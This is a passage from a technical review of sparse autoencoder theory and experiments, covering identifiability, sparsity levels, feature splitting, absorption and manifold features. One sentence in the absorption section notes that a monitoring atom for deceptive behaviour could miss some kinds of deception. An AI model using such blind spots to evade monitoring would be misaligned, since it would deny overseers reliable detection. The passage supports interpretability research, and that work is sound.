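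To measure this, they compute the eigenvalues of the group's matrix of inner products and average their squared distances from 1. This average equals the sum of the squared inner products between different atoms, counting each pair in both orders, divided by the number of atoms in the group. It is 0 for the horizontal and vertical atoms and 0.5 for the horizontal and diagonal ones.

Nelson and colleagues applied the measure to autoencoders with 4,096 atoms and k = 40, trained on layer 12 of Pythia-160M, which has 768 dimensions. For each input they took the 80 atoms with the largest encoder outputs, since these are likely to overlap the most. The measure averaged 0.183 for a TopK autoencoder, compared with about 79/768 = 0.103 for 80 random atoms. These values correspond to typical inner products of 0.048 and 0.036, so the learned atoms were only moderately worse than random ones.

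A low average is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that the condition holds. Two identical atoms among the 80 would add only 0.025 to the measure, yet some nonzero codes on the group would then produce a zero vector, and the approximate RIP would fail.

### When two runs must agree

Nelson and colleagues also prove that the atoms and codes of two autoencoders must nearly match if both autoencoders satisfy the approximate RIP with δ below 1, both have a small enough error on almost every input, and two further assumptions about the codes hold. The mismatch shrinks to zero along with the error.

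One assumption is that every atom is the only one shared by some pair of supports. The other is that inputs with the same support vary enough to fill all k dimensions. The proof resembles the earlier argument about intersecting subspaces, but it allows for errors:

1. Inputs with the same k active atoms lie close to one k-dimensional subspace. If enough varied inputs share a support in both autoencoders, the small error forces the two subspaces almost to coincide.
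2. Take two supports that have only one atom in common. Their subspaces meet in the line through that atom, so the other autoencoder must have an atom close to the same line.
3. The approximate RIP prevents two atoms from having the same partner, so the matching is one-to-one.
4. Once the atoms match, any large difference between the codes would produce a large difference between the reconstructions, which the small error rules out.

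The theorem doesn't require every combination of atoms to occur, which makes it much more realistic than the older uniqueness theorems. But related features can still violate its assumptions. For example, if a tennis atom is active only when a sport atom is, any two supports that contain the tennis atom also share the sport atom.

After the paper was accepted, Nelson and colleagues began checking the proof with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments. They found that the original assumption about variation was too weak and replaced it. Lean has now verified the main argument, but not the step that derives the argument's diversity condition from the new assumption.

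They also caution that the theorem concerns agreement between autoencoders and doesn't guarantee that either has found the true features.

### How small the error has to be

The theorem requires the length of the error, ε, to satisfy

ε ≤ ζ(1 − δ)α / (8√k(α + 2)), with α = √(1 − (2δ/(1 + δ))²).

The number ζ measures how much the codes on one support vary, and it can't exceed the length of a code. Nelson and colleagues scale every input to length 1. With k = 40, even the most favourable values of δ and ζ limit the error to about 0.007, or 0.7% of the input's length.

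On Pythia, the TopK autoencoder's mean squared error was 0.166, or a typical error of 41% of the input's length. The most accurate model in the study had a mean squared error of 0.148, or 38%. Both errors are more than 50 times too large for the theorem to apply, so it guarantees nothing about these autoencoders. The autoencoders could still agree, because the theorem's condition is sufficient but not necessary.

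### Three changes to the autoencoder

Nelson and colleagues modified the TopK autoencoder in three steps. AbsTopK keeps the k coefficients with the largest absolute values. Their identifiable sparse autoencoder, iSAE, also penalises overlap among the atoms that the approximate RIP measure examines. The full model, iSAE-ME, replaces the encoder's single pass with five rounds, similar to learned iterative thresholding.

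They compared the versions on Pythia and on artificial data of the same size, with 4,096 random atoms in 768 dimensions and 40 active atoms per vector. The table gives the mean squared error, the average similarity between the atoms of two runs, and the overlap of their supports. The overlap is the number of atoms active in both codes divided by the number active in either:

| Version | Artificial: error | Atoms | Supports | Pythia: error | Atoms | Supports |
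|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.447 | 0.606 | 0.113 | 0.166 | 0.813 | 0.398 |
| AbsTopK | 0.318 | 0.935 | 0.487 | 0.177 | 0.873 | 0.631 |
| iSAE | 0.318 | 0.933 | 0.487 | 0.179 | 0.858 | 0.526 |
| iSAE-ME | 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.148 | 0.797 | 0.375 |

On the artificial data, two runs of the full model learned almost the same atoms and codes. The encoder had been the main obstacle to such agreement. When Nelson and colleagues used orthogonal matching pursuit with the AbsTopK dictionaries, the overlap of supports rose from 0.487 to 0.914. The full model's error was still several times too large for the theorem to apply, so runs can agree almost perfectly even when the theorem's conditions are not met.

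The TopK result looks worse than it should because the artificial codes had both positive and negative coefficients. An autoencoder with positive coefficients needs two atoms for each of the 4,096 directions, or 8,192 in total, and this one had only 4,096. The jump from 0.606 to 0.935 is therefore weak evidence about features that are simply present or absent. The data were also easy in another way, because Nelson and colleagues drew 4,096 Gaussian numbers for each vector and kept only the 40 largest in magnitude. The active coefficients were therefore typically at least 2.6 in magnitude, while the inactive ones were exactly zero.

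On Pythia, the multistep encoder reduced the error but also reduced agreement between runs. Its overlap of 0.375 means two runs shared about 22 of 40 active atoms, compared with 31 for AbsTopK. On DINOv2 image activations, the full model likewise had the lowest error and the least agreement. Nelson and colleagues suspect that training gets stuck in different solutions, though they also mention that the dictionaries may be too small. The activations may also not follow the sparse model closely, in which case many different dictionaries could fit about equally well.

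Orthogonal matching pursuit didn't help on Pythia either. With the AbsTopK dictionaries, it gave an overlap of 0.398, compared with 0.631 for the encoder. Two simple encoders trained on the same data may select similar atoms even when the dictionary allows several good codes, while a pursuit algorithm can switch atoms because of a small difference. If so, agreement between codes depends partly on the encoder.

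Greater stability made little difference to usefulness in these tests. In all four versions, a few atoms identified known properties of a text with an accuracy between 0.906 and 0.909.

### What an ordinary autoencoder recovers in theory

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, analyse a simpler autoencoder whose encoder is the transpose of its decoder. They assume that features are independent and never negative, and that overlapping atoms form opposite pairs or regular polygons, as in the toy models of superposition. Under these assumptions, they show that the true atoms minimise the autoencoder's reconstruction error but the codes can still be wrong.

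Their first example has atoms (1,0), (0,1) and (0,−1) with coefficients 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8. The contributions of the two opposite atoms mostly cancel, leaving the vector (0.5, 0.2), and the autoencoder returns the code (0.5, 0.2, 0). This code gives the strongest feature a coefficient of 0.2 instead of 1.0 and misses the third feature entirely.

Any method that looks for the sparsest code would make the same error as the autoencoder, because the autoencoder's code reconstructs the vector exactly with fewer atoms than the true code. The vector no longer contains the information needed to recover the original coefficients.

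Their second example does show a weakness of the encoder. It has three atoms 120 degrees apart, with coefficients 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. These atoms sum to zero, so subtracting 0.3 from every coefficient leaves the vector unchanged, and (0.4, 0.2, 0) is the sparsest non-negative code. The autoencoder returns (0.3, 0, 0), which misses the second feature as well as the third.

Cui and colleagues prove that these problems disappear when features are extremely sparse. Almost every nonzero input then has only one active feature, which the encoder recovers correctly, but the Pythia experiments had 40 active atoms per input. The theorem also assumes that no two atoms have a positive inner product, which is possible for at most 2d vectors in d dimensions. In 768 dimensions the limit is 1,536 atoms, so the result can't cover a dictionary of 4,096.

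For less sparse features, Cui and colleagues propose giving less weight to the error in dimensions that mix more features. They report that this makes the learned features more interpretable.

### Does good reconstruction mean the features are right?

Artificial data allow a direct comparison of reconstruction and recovery. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, created 3,200 random atoms in 100 dimensions and made an average of 20 active at a time. Their autoencoders had the correct number of atoms and the correct sparsity. They counted a true atom as recovered if its similarity to some learned atom was above 0.8.

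When all 3,200 features were equally common, a TopK autoencoder recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, which limits the average number of active atoms across a batch instead of fixing the number for each input, recovered only 3, though it still explained about 67% of the variance. Two other recent types, JumpReLU and Matryoshka autoencoders, also recovered almost none.

Another test used more realistic frequencies, with the most common features occurring thousands of times as often as the rarest. All four autoencoders explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others only 7% to 9%. Nearly all the features they found were among the most common.

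Good reconstruction is easy in this setting because 3,200 atoms cover 100 dimensions densely. The closest of 3,200 random atoms typically has an inner product of about 0.36 with a given unit vector, so it alone explains about 13% of the vector's squared length. Twenty well-chosen atoms can therefore explain most of a vector even if none of them is a true feature.

The test is also harder than the classical theory allows for. By the phase transition calculation, basis pursuit needs about 117 dimensions to recover 20 positive coefficients among 3,200, and the data had only 100. Basis pursuit would therefore fail on many of these inputs even with the true dictionary. TopK still recovered the atoms when their frequencies were equal, so the shortage of dimensions doesn't explain why the other autoencoders did worse in that case.

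*SynthSAEBench* uses a less crowded space, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions and an average of 34 active at a time. It also includes correlated features and hierarchies, such as a "dog" feature that can be active only when "animal" is. No autoencoder recovered the features perfectly. Among those with 4,096 atoms, Matryoshka autoencoders matched the true features best but reconstructed the data poorly, so selecting for the lowest reconstruction error would not have picked the autoencoder with the best atoms.

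### Comparing trained atoms with random ones

The true features of real activations are unknown, so Korznikov and colleagues asked how well an autoencoder could score without learning properly. Coates and Ng had made a similar comparison for images, using randomly chosen patches.

Korznikov and colleagues trained autoencoders with 73,728 atoms on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and restricted some of them in one of three ways. One version kept its atoms fixed at random directions. Another allowed each atom to move but kept its similarity to its random starting direction at 0.8 or more. The third fixed the encoder weights at random values and trained only the thresholds and the atoms. These are the results for BatchTopK with 160 active atoms, averaged over three runs:

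| Version | Variance explained | Probing, one atom | Probing, five atoms | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Atoms kept near random start | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Atoms fixed | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Encoder fixed | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

Random guessing would score 0.5 on probing. Causal editing tests whether one attribute, such as a city's country, can be changed without changing the others. Automatic interpretability scores were also close, at 0.90 for the fully trained version and 0.88 for the one whose atoms stayed near their random start.

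No restricted version came close to fully trained autoencoders on every measure, so Korznikov and colleagues go somewhat too far in concluding that the restricted versions match them. The version with fixed atoms did well at probing and badly at editing, while the one with atoms kept near their initial values did the reverse. Full training was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons for probing with one atom and 20 of 30 for editing, and it was better in all 30 for variance explained.

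The restricted versions could also learn a good deal. With fixed atoms, the encoder could still learn when each atom should be active, and probing uses only the codes. The limit of 0.8 allows an atom to consist of 0.8 times its starting direction plus 0.6 times a learned direction. Its inner product with a true feature could then be 0.6, compared with about 0.02 for a random atom in 2,304 dimensions. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that an atom is practically certain not to come within 0.8 of a given feature, but partial alignment may be enough for editing. When they tightened the limit to 0.95, the editing score fell from 0.728 to 0.681. With fixed random atoms, it was 0.562.

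The comparison still shows that a high score on these tests is weak evidence that a dictionary has recovered the true features. Even with random encoder weights, probing a single atom gave a score of 0.638, more than halfway from the score for guessing to the score after full training. With tens of thousands of atoms to choose from, some will correlate with almost any property by chance.

Benchmarks can be tested in the same way. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses the artificial features from *SynthSAEBench* to compare 35 trained autoencoders with versions that have random weights or shuffled atoms, and with an ideal autoencoder that has the true atoms and codes. A benchmark that measures recovery should rank the ideal autoencoder first and the damaged versions last.

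## What do learned features look like when the model's assumptions fail?

The classical theory assumes that we know the number of atoms and the sparsity level, that features vary fairly independently, and that each feature is a single direction. But for a language model, nobody knows the right value of either number. Many features also imply one another, and some properties, such as dates, vary continuously. A learning algorithm still returns a dictionary in these conditions, often with atoms that look meaningful.

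### More atoms, finer features

Larger autoencoders tend to use several atoms for a feature that smaller ones represent with one, a pattern researchers call feature splitting. In an early example cited in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026), a small autoencoder had one atom for base64, a way of writing data as text, while a larger one had separate atoms for base64 digits, letters and ASCII characters.

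With an ℓ1 penalty, features can keep splitting as the dictionary grows. Suppose the vector (1,1) uses the horizontal and vertical atoms with coefficients of 1, which gives an ℓ1 norm of 2. A diagonal atom reproduces the vector with a coefficient of 1.41. Giving a vector its own atom therefore lowers the penalty if there are atoms to spare. Dorrell shows that a wide enough dictionary ends up with one atom for each ray of data, where a ray is a half-line starting at the offset b that the decoder adds. If the objective is the squared error plus 2λ times the ℓ1 norm, adding an atom lowers it as long as some data vector has a residual longer than λ. In one test, a dictionary of 30 atoms trained on a cross in the plane used only four, one for each arm. Activations rarely lie on exactly the same ray, so the number of atoms can keep growing with the data instead of settling at the number of features.

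Peng and colleagues reach a more hopeful conclusion by assuming that a true dictionary of M atoms exists, that each text uses at most K of them, and that the dictionary satisfies the lower half of the restricted isometry property, which keeps atoms distinguishable. If the texts vary enough for every combination of K atoms, any other dictionary that has this property and represents the texts exactly must use at least K atoms for some text, or at least 2K if it has fewer than M atoms in total.

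The two results are compatible because no finite data set meets the theorem's condition on variation. The condition requires that no finite collection of smaller subspaces contain all the codes for a given support, but n codes always fit on n lines. A dictionary can therefore assign one atom to each training vector without contradicting the theorem.

### How much does a small dictionary recover?

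Real dictionaries probably have fewer atoms than the network has features, and they don't reconstruct exactly. For this case, Peng and colleagues prove what they call the recovery principle. Let pᵢ be the probability that atom i is active, and let T(m) be the sum of these probabilities for all atoms except the m most common. A learned dictionary of m atoms recovers atom i if

pᵢ ≥ C·T(m),

where the constant C doesn't depend on m or M. Enlarging the dictionary should thus add rarer atoms while keeping the common ones. The theorem requires the correct K, an error within a constant factor of the best possible, and coefficients that cover their whole range. No feature may always accompany another.

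The guarantee covers few atoms. Suppose the i-th most common atom has probability proportional to i^(−1.5). The tail then sums to about 2m^(−0.5) in the same units, so the condition holds for i up to a constant times m^(1/3). Leaving out the constant, that is 16 atoms for m = 4,096 and about 51 for m = 131,072, which is 0.04% of that dictionary. If the exponent is 1.1 instead of 1.5, the guarantee covers only about 3 atoms in the larger dictionary. Peng and colleagues recovered a much larger share in simulations and suspect that the bound can be improved.

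They then tested the principle on gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b, embedding models that turn a whole text into one vector, with 3,072 and 4,096 dimensions respectively. They trained TopK autoencoders on 90 million texts, with 512 to 131,072 atoms and k rising from 32 to 128.

In the 4,096-atom dictionaries, 72.6% of atoms for Gemini and 69.4% for Nemotron had a match in all five larger dictionaries. That is nearly 3,000 atoms, far more than the theorem can account for. Between 16,384-atom dictionaries trained on different data sets, 26% to 59% of atoms matched. Principal components, used for comparison, matched in at most 15% of cases, with a median of 1%.

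A match required an inner product of at least 0.7, which allows an angle of up to 46 degrees. Such a match would almost never occur by chance in thousands of dimensions, but the matched atoms can still differ. An equal mixture of two orthogonal atoms has an inner product of 0.707 with each of them, so a mixture in a small dictionary can match a pure atom in a larger one. The results are therefore good evidence that dictionaries share structure across sizes and data sets, but weaker evidence that the shared directions are the true atoms. Peng and colleagues also leave for future work a test of the principle on a language model's internal activations, where most interpretability researchers use autoencoders.

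### What a wrong sparsity level does

Users often choose k as a compromise between sparsity and reconstruction error. But if k is too low, an incorrect dictionary can have a lower error than the true one. Suppose the true atoms are horizontal and vertical and the two features often occur together. With k = 1, the squared errors per vector are:

| Data vector | Copies | True atoms | Horizontal and diagonal atoms |
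|---|---|---|---|
| (1,0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (0,1) | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| (1,1) | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 4 | 2 | 0.5 |

Replacing the vertical atom with the diagonal one cuts the total error to a quarter. With k = 2 and non-negative coefficients, the true atoms reproduce every data point exactly, but the pair containing the diagonal atom can't reproduce (0,1).

*Sparse but Wrong* reports the same effect in trained autoencoders. In one experiment, five orthogonal features were each active 40% of the time, so two were active on average. One of the five was positively correlated with the other four. An autoencoder with an average of two active atoms learned all five features. Another started at the correct solution but was allowed an average of only 1.8 active atoms. Training moved it away from that solution, and the atoms for the other four features each gained a component of the feature correlated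 with them. When the correlation was negative, that component was negative.

A larger experiment had 50 features, of which 11 were active on average. With only five active atoms allowed, the trained autoencoder had a mean squared error of 2.73, while an autoencoder with the true atoms had 4.88. The paper also proves that the true dictionary is not even a local minimum when the sparsity level is too low. Allowing 18 active atoms, which was too many, also produced mixed atoms, but many other atoms were still correct.

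Correcting the number of active atoms later in training doesn't always help. An autoencoder that started with 20 active atoms and gradually moved to 11 learned the correct features, but one that started with two and moved to 11 kept many incorrect ones, probably because it was stuck in a local minimum.

### Choosing k without knowing the features

Mixed atoms overlap more because several of them contain parts of the same feature. *Sparse but Wrong* therefore proposes training autoencoders at several sparsity levels and computing the average absolute inner product between the atoms within each one. In the toy experiments, this average was lowest at the correct sparsity level. On Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, with 32,768 atoms, it rose sharply when fewer than about 200 atoms were active. Classifiers that each used a few atoms, tested on more than 100 tasks, were also most accurate when near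 200 atoms were active. Many public autoencoders have fewer than 100 active atoms, and the paper concludes that most use too few.

The measure is better at ruling out very low levels than at finding the best one. On Gemma it hardly changed over a wide range, and at 750 active atoms some atoms seemed to have become purer while others had become more mixed. It also relies on the true features being nearly orthogonal, as they were in the toy data. If related features have similar directions, the dictionary with the least overlap isn't necessarily the correct one.

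A sparsity level of k = 200 is also close to the limit of what the classical theory supports. With m = 32,768 random atoms, the simple formula for basis pursuit requires about 2,290 dimensions, and Gemma-2-2B has 2,304. Reading that many features with a one-pass encoder is harder than with basis pursuit.

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) also tested the same model, looking for atoms that identify a word's first letter, and found that much lower levels worked best. These atoms were most accurate when about 25 to 50 atoms were active in the first half of the network and 50 to 100 in the second. The best level varied from letter to letter, and the paper warns against inferring a single optimum from the results. There may be no one value of k that suits every feature.

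### How a parent feature disappears

Language has many hierarchies in which one feature implies another. Every time the word "short" occurs, for example, a word starting with S occurs too. Call "starts with S" the parent and "short" the child, with atoms a₁ and a₂ and coefficients z₁ and z₂. For any number λ,

z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ = (z₁ + λz₂)a₁ + z₂(a₂ − λa₁).

The two sides are the same vector, so they have the same reconstruction error. Suppose both coefficients are 1 for "short", and take λ = −1. The parent's coefficient becomes 0 and the child's atom becomes a₁ + a₂. For other words starting with S, z₂ is 0 and nothing changes. "Short" now needs one active atom instead of two, but the "starts with S" atom is inactive for it even though the word starts with S.

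Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption. If the parent is horizontal and the child vertical, the data are (1,0) and (1,1), and absorption replaces the vertical atom with the diagonal one. The ℓ1 norm of the coefficients for (1,1) then falls from 2 to 1.41. If the child sometimes occurred alone, as (0,1), the new dictionary could not reproduce it with non-negative coefficients, so features that don't form a hierarchy are protected from absorption.

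To test the explanation, Chanin and colleagues trained a small autoencoder on four orthogonal features. It recovered all four when they were independent. When the second could occur only together with the first, the second feature's atom also included the first feature's direction, and the first feature's atom stopped responding whenever both were present. The two features that remained independent were unaffected.

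The same pattern appeared in Gemma-2-2B. One atom in an autoencoder for layer 3 seemed to represent "starts with S" but didn't respond to "short", while another atom responded to variants of that word. The second atom's inner product with the "starts with S" direction was only 0.12, about a fifth of the first atom's, but it was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount of that direction. Removing the second atom greatly weakened the model's ability to name the first letter. Removing everything in that atom except its component along the "starts with S" direction had no significant effect.

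Chanin and colleagues then measured how often this happens. They counted a word as a case of absorption if a linear classifier identified its first letter correctly, the autoencoder's first-letter atoms missed it, and a single other atom accounted for most of the effect on the model's answer. Absorption occurred in every autoencoder they tested, and was more common with more atoms or sparser codes. The count is probably too low, because it leaves out cases where several atoms share the parent's direction or the parent's atom responds weakly. It also can't cover the later layers, where the model has already moved the spelling information to another word's position.

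Absorption is a serious problem for monitoring because an atom for deceptive behaviour could look right in all its strongest examples and still miss kinds of deception for which the dictionary has more specific atoms.

### Why an optimal dictionary avoids hierarchies

Dorrell shows that the ℓ1 objective itself favours absorption, so absorption isn't a failure of training. As in the earlier example of turning the vertical atom, vectors that contain both features pull the child's atom towards the parent's. Only vectors that contain the child alone could hold it in place, and in a hierarchy the child never appears without the parent.

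Dorrell's general condition extends the argument to atoms at any angle. For two features, the second one's scaled coefficient is its coefficient minus the mean, divided by the distance between the mean and the minimum. The negative of the inner product between the atoms must lie within the range of values this scaled coefficient takes while the first feature is inactive. If "labrador" is active only when "dog" is, then its scaled coefficient is always −1 while "dog" is inactive. The inner product would have to be 1, making the two atoms identical, so a parent and child can't remain separate features in an optimal dictionary.

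Splitting solves the problem by replacing "dog" with separate, mutually exclusive breeds. Absorption also makes the atoms mutually exclusive, but it keeps a "dog" atom that now means "dog of none of the listed breeds". A missing child feature can also distort its parent. If the dictionary contains "dog" but not "labrador", the "dog" atom includes some of the labrador direction.

Dorrell checked about 3,700 features of an autoencoder trained on GPT-2 Small and found no pair that violated the condition on ordinary English web text. Some pairs violated it on French and German Wikipedia, on code, and on activations from other layers. In French text, an atom for French loan words was active so widely that it became the parent of a grammatical atom. The absence of parent and child features in an autoencoder is therefore not evidence that the network lacks hierarchies. The condition is necessary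 but not sufficient, and it applies to ideal dictionary learning with an ℓ1 penalty rather than to any particular encoder.

### Does splitting come from the data or the settings?

Chanin and colleagues conclude that changing the number of atoms or the sparsity level is unlikely to remove absorption, but Peng and colleagues think lost parent features return once the dictionary and k are both large enough.

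Their clearest example is an atom for words beginning with "a" in the Gemini autoencoders. The table gives the share of words with each two-letter beginning for which the atom was active:

| Atoms in dictionary | k | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 32 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 128 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

In the mid-sized dictionary, separate atoms for "ab", "ap" and "as" represented most of those words instead, and each contained part of the general "a" direction. The largest dictionary had both the separate atoms and a general one that worked for nearly all the words.

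Peng and colleagues explain this by the number of atoms available to a family of features, such as a parent "pet" with the children "dog" and "cat". One atom can represent only an average of the family, which responds to every pet. With two atoms, the best choice is "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", so no atom responds to all pets. With three atoms, the parent and both children can each have their own.

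But k matters at least as much as size. The dip in the middle disappeared when Peng and colleagues gave the smaller dictionaries the same k as the largest ones. They conclude that splitting may result mainly from setting k too low, which agrees with *Sparse but Wrong*.

The type of penalty may explain part of the disagreement. An ℓ1 penalty favors absorption at every dictionary size, because one coefficient of 1.41 always adds less to the penalty than two coefficients of 1. Absorption helps a TopK autoencoder only if the freed place in the code can be used for something else, and when k is high enough, an extra place helps little. Peng and colleagues found 114,762 pairs of parent and child atoms in their largest Gemini autoencoder, including a chain from food to potatoes to hash browns. Dorrell's condition rules out strict pairs of this kind under an ℓ1 penalty. Chanin and colleagues found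 absorption in TopK autoencoders on Llama 3.2 1B too, but a k that was too low could have caused it.

The strengths of the features also matter. In Chanin and colleagues' toy data, every active feature had a coefficient of 1, so "pet plus dog" reproduced its inputs perfectly and a separate parent atom could not have lowered the error. If the strengths vary independently, a single combined atom can no longer fit the inputs exactly, and separate atoms become useful. Peng and colleagues' theorem for hierarchies assumes such variation. It also allows the child to be stronger than the parent. A negative λ would then give the parent a negative coefficient, which the codes can't contain. A positive λ changes the child's direction but leaves both atoms active on the same inputs. The theorem therefore guarantees recovery of when each feature is active, but not of the child's direction.

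Spelling may be closer to the fixed case, since a word either starts with S or doesn't. One could settle the dispute by measuring Chanin and colleagues' absorption rate in TopK autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B with more than 65,000 atoms and a k of 200 or more. Their tests on Gemma stopped at about 65,000 atoms and used a different type of autoencoder.

### When neighbouring inputs depend on each other

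Features can also depend on each other across inputs. In a vision model, a lawn may cover dozens of adjacent patches. The usual objective adds up a separate error and penalty for each patch, so rearranging the patches doesn't change it. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* argues that this objective encourages autoencoders to split one object among several atoms and leave holes in the area an atom covers.

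Suppose two neighbouring patches both have the vector (3, 1) on the three-atom dictionary. With k = 2, coding one as (3, 1, 0) and the other as (2, 0, √2) is as good as using the same code for both. A penalty on the squared difference between neighbouring codes adds 4 if the patches have these different codes and nothing if they share one. The paper's Spatial-SAE works on this principle. It divides each code into a smooth part, which should resemble the neighbours' codes, and a local part for edges and small objects, which should differ from them.

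On artificial images with known features, the spatial version improved recovery in 288 of 300 settings, but it had an advantage because the images followed the same spatial model as the method. On DINOv2 activations, its atoms matched labelled concepts better and covered more complete regions, but it reconstructed fine detail less accurately. The penalty rewards complete regions, so the match with labelled concepts is the stronger evidence.

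### Structure that is not a set of directions

Some variables are active too often to be sparse. For instance, autoencoders on Gemma 2 have atoms that respond to between 10% and 50% of inputs and come in pairs pointing in opposite directions. Dorrell explains the pairs by working out the best dictionary for data on a single line. If a variable is at its minimum more than half the time, one atom is enough. Otherwise, the offset b moves to the median and the dictionary needs two opposite atoms, one for each side of the median. The two atoms in a pair may therefore be halves of one ordinary variable, even if each has its own plausible explanation.

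Other properties lie on curves or surfaces, called manifolds. Dates, for example, could form a circle, with December next to January. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways an autoencoder can represent a manifold. It can use a small group of atoms whose combinations contain the whole manifold, or it can tile the manifold with atoms that each respond to one small region.

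For a circle of radius 1 in the plane, four atoms pointing right, up, left and down reproduce every point exactly, with at most two active. Twelve atoms spaced 30 degrees apart can instead tile the circle, with one active atom per point and a squared error of at most 0.07. Doubling the number of tiles reduces the maximum squared error to 0.02. An ℓ1 penalty favours tiling because the coefficients for a point halfway between two of the four atoms have an ℓ1 norm of 1.41, compared with 1 when a single atom points directly at it. Enlarging the dictionary therefore keeps producing narrower tiles.

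The boundaries of each tile are arbitrary, even though a tile might look like a meaningful feature, such as "late March". If another run placed its twelve tiles halfway between the first run's, each atom would have an inner product of 0.97 with its match from the first run. Most tests of agreement would count the two sets as the same features, even though they divide the year differently.

Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, replace the inner product with a quadratic function of the activation vector. The simplest example with two directions is

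z = (w₁ · y)² + (w₂ · y)².

If w₁ and w₂ are the horizontal and vertical directions, z equals 1 at every point of the circle, so one unit detects the whole shape. Projecting the vector onto w₁ and w₂ gives its position on the circle. Squaring the inner products is necessary because adding them unsquared would only give the inner product with a third direction, w₁ + w₂. The disadvantage of squaring is that z is the same for y and −y.

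Dooms and colleagues report that such shapes are common in language models and that units combining several directions lower the reconstruction error. The examples they picked from Qwen 3.5 include one unit for years and another for words related to the United States. Autoencoders with different assumptions about shape learned different dictionaries but found the same subspace of the activations. The subspace may therefore be a more stable target than the individual atoms inside it.

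Peng and colleagues reply that manifolds are compatible with separate atoms, because atoms with unrelated directions can trace a curve if their coefficients depend on one another. In their dictionaries, small groups of atoms reproduced the shapes formed by dates and colours. The four atoms on the circle also trace a curve in this way. But rotating all four by the same angle gives an equally good dictionary, so data spread evenly around a circle don't single out any particular directions. The recovery principle doesn't help choose between these dictionaries, because it requires the coefficients to fill a region rather than a curve.
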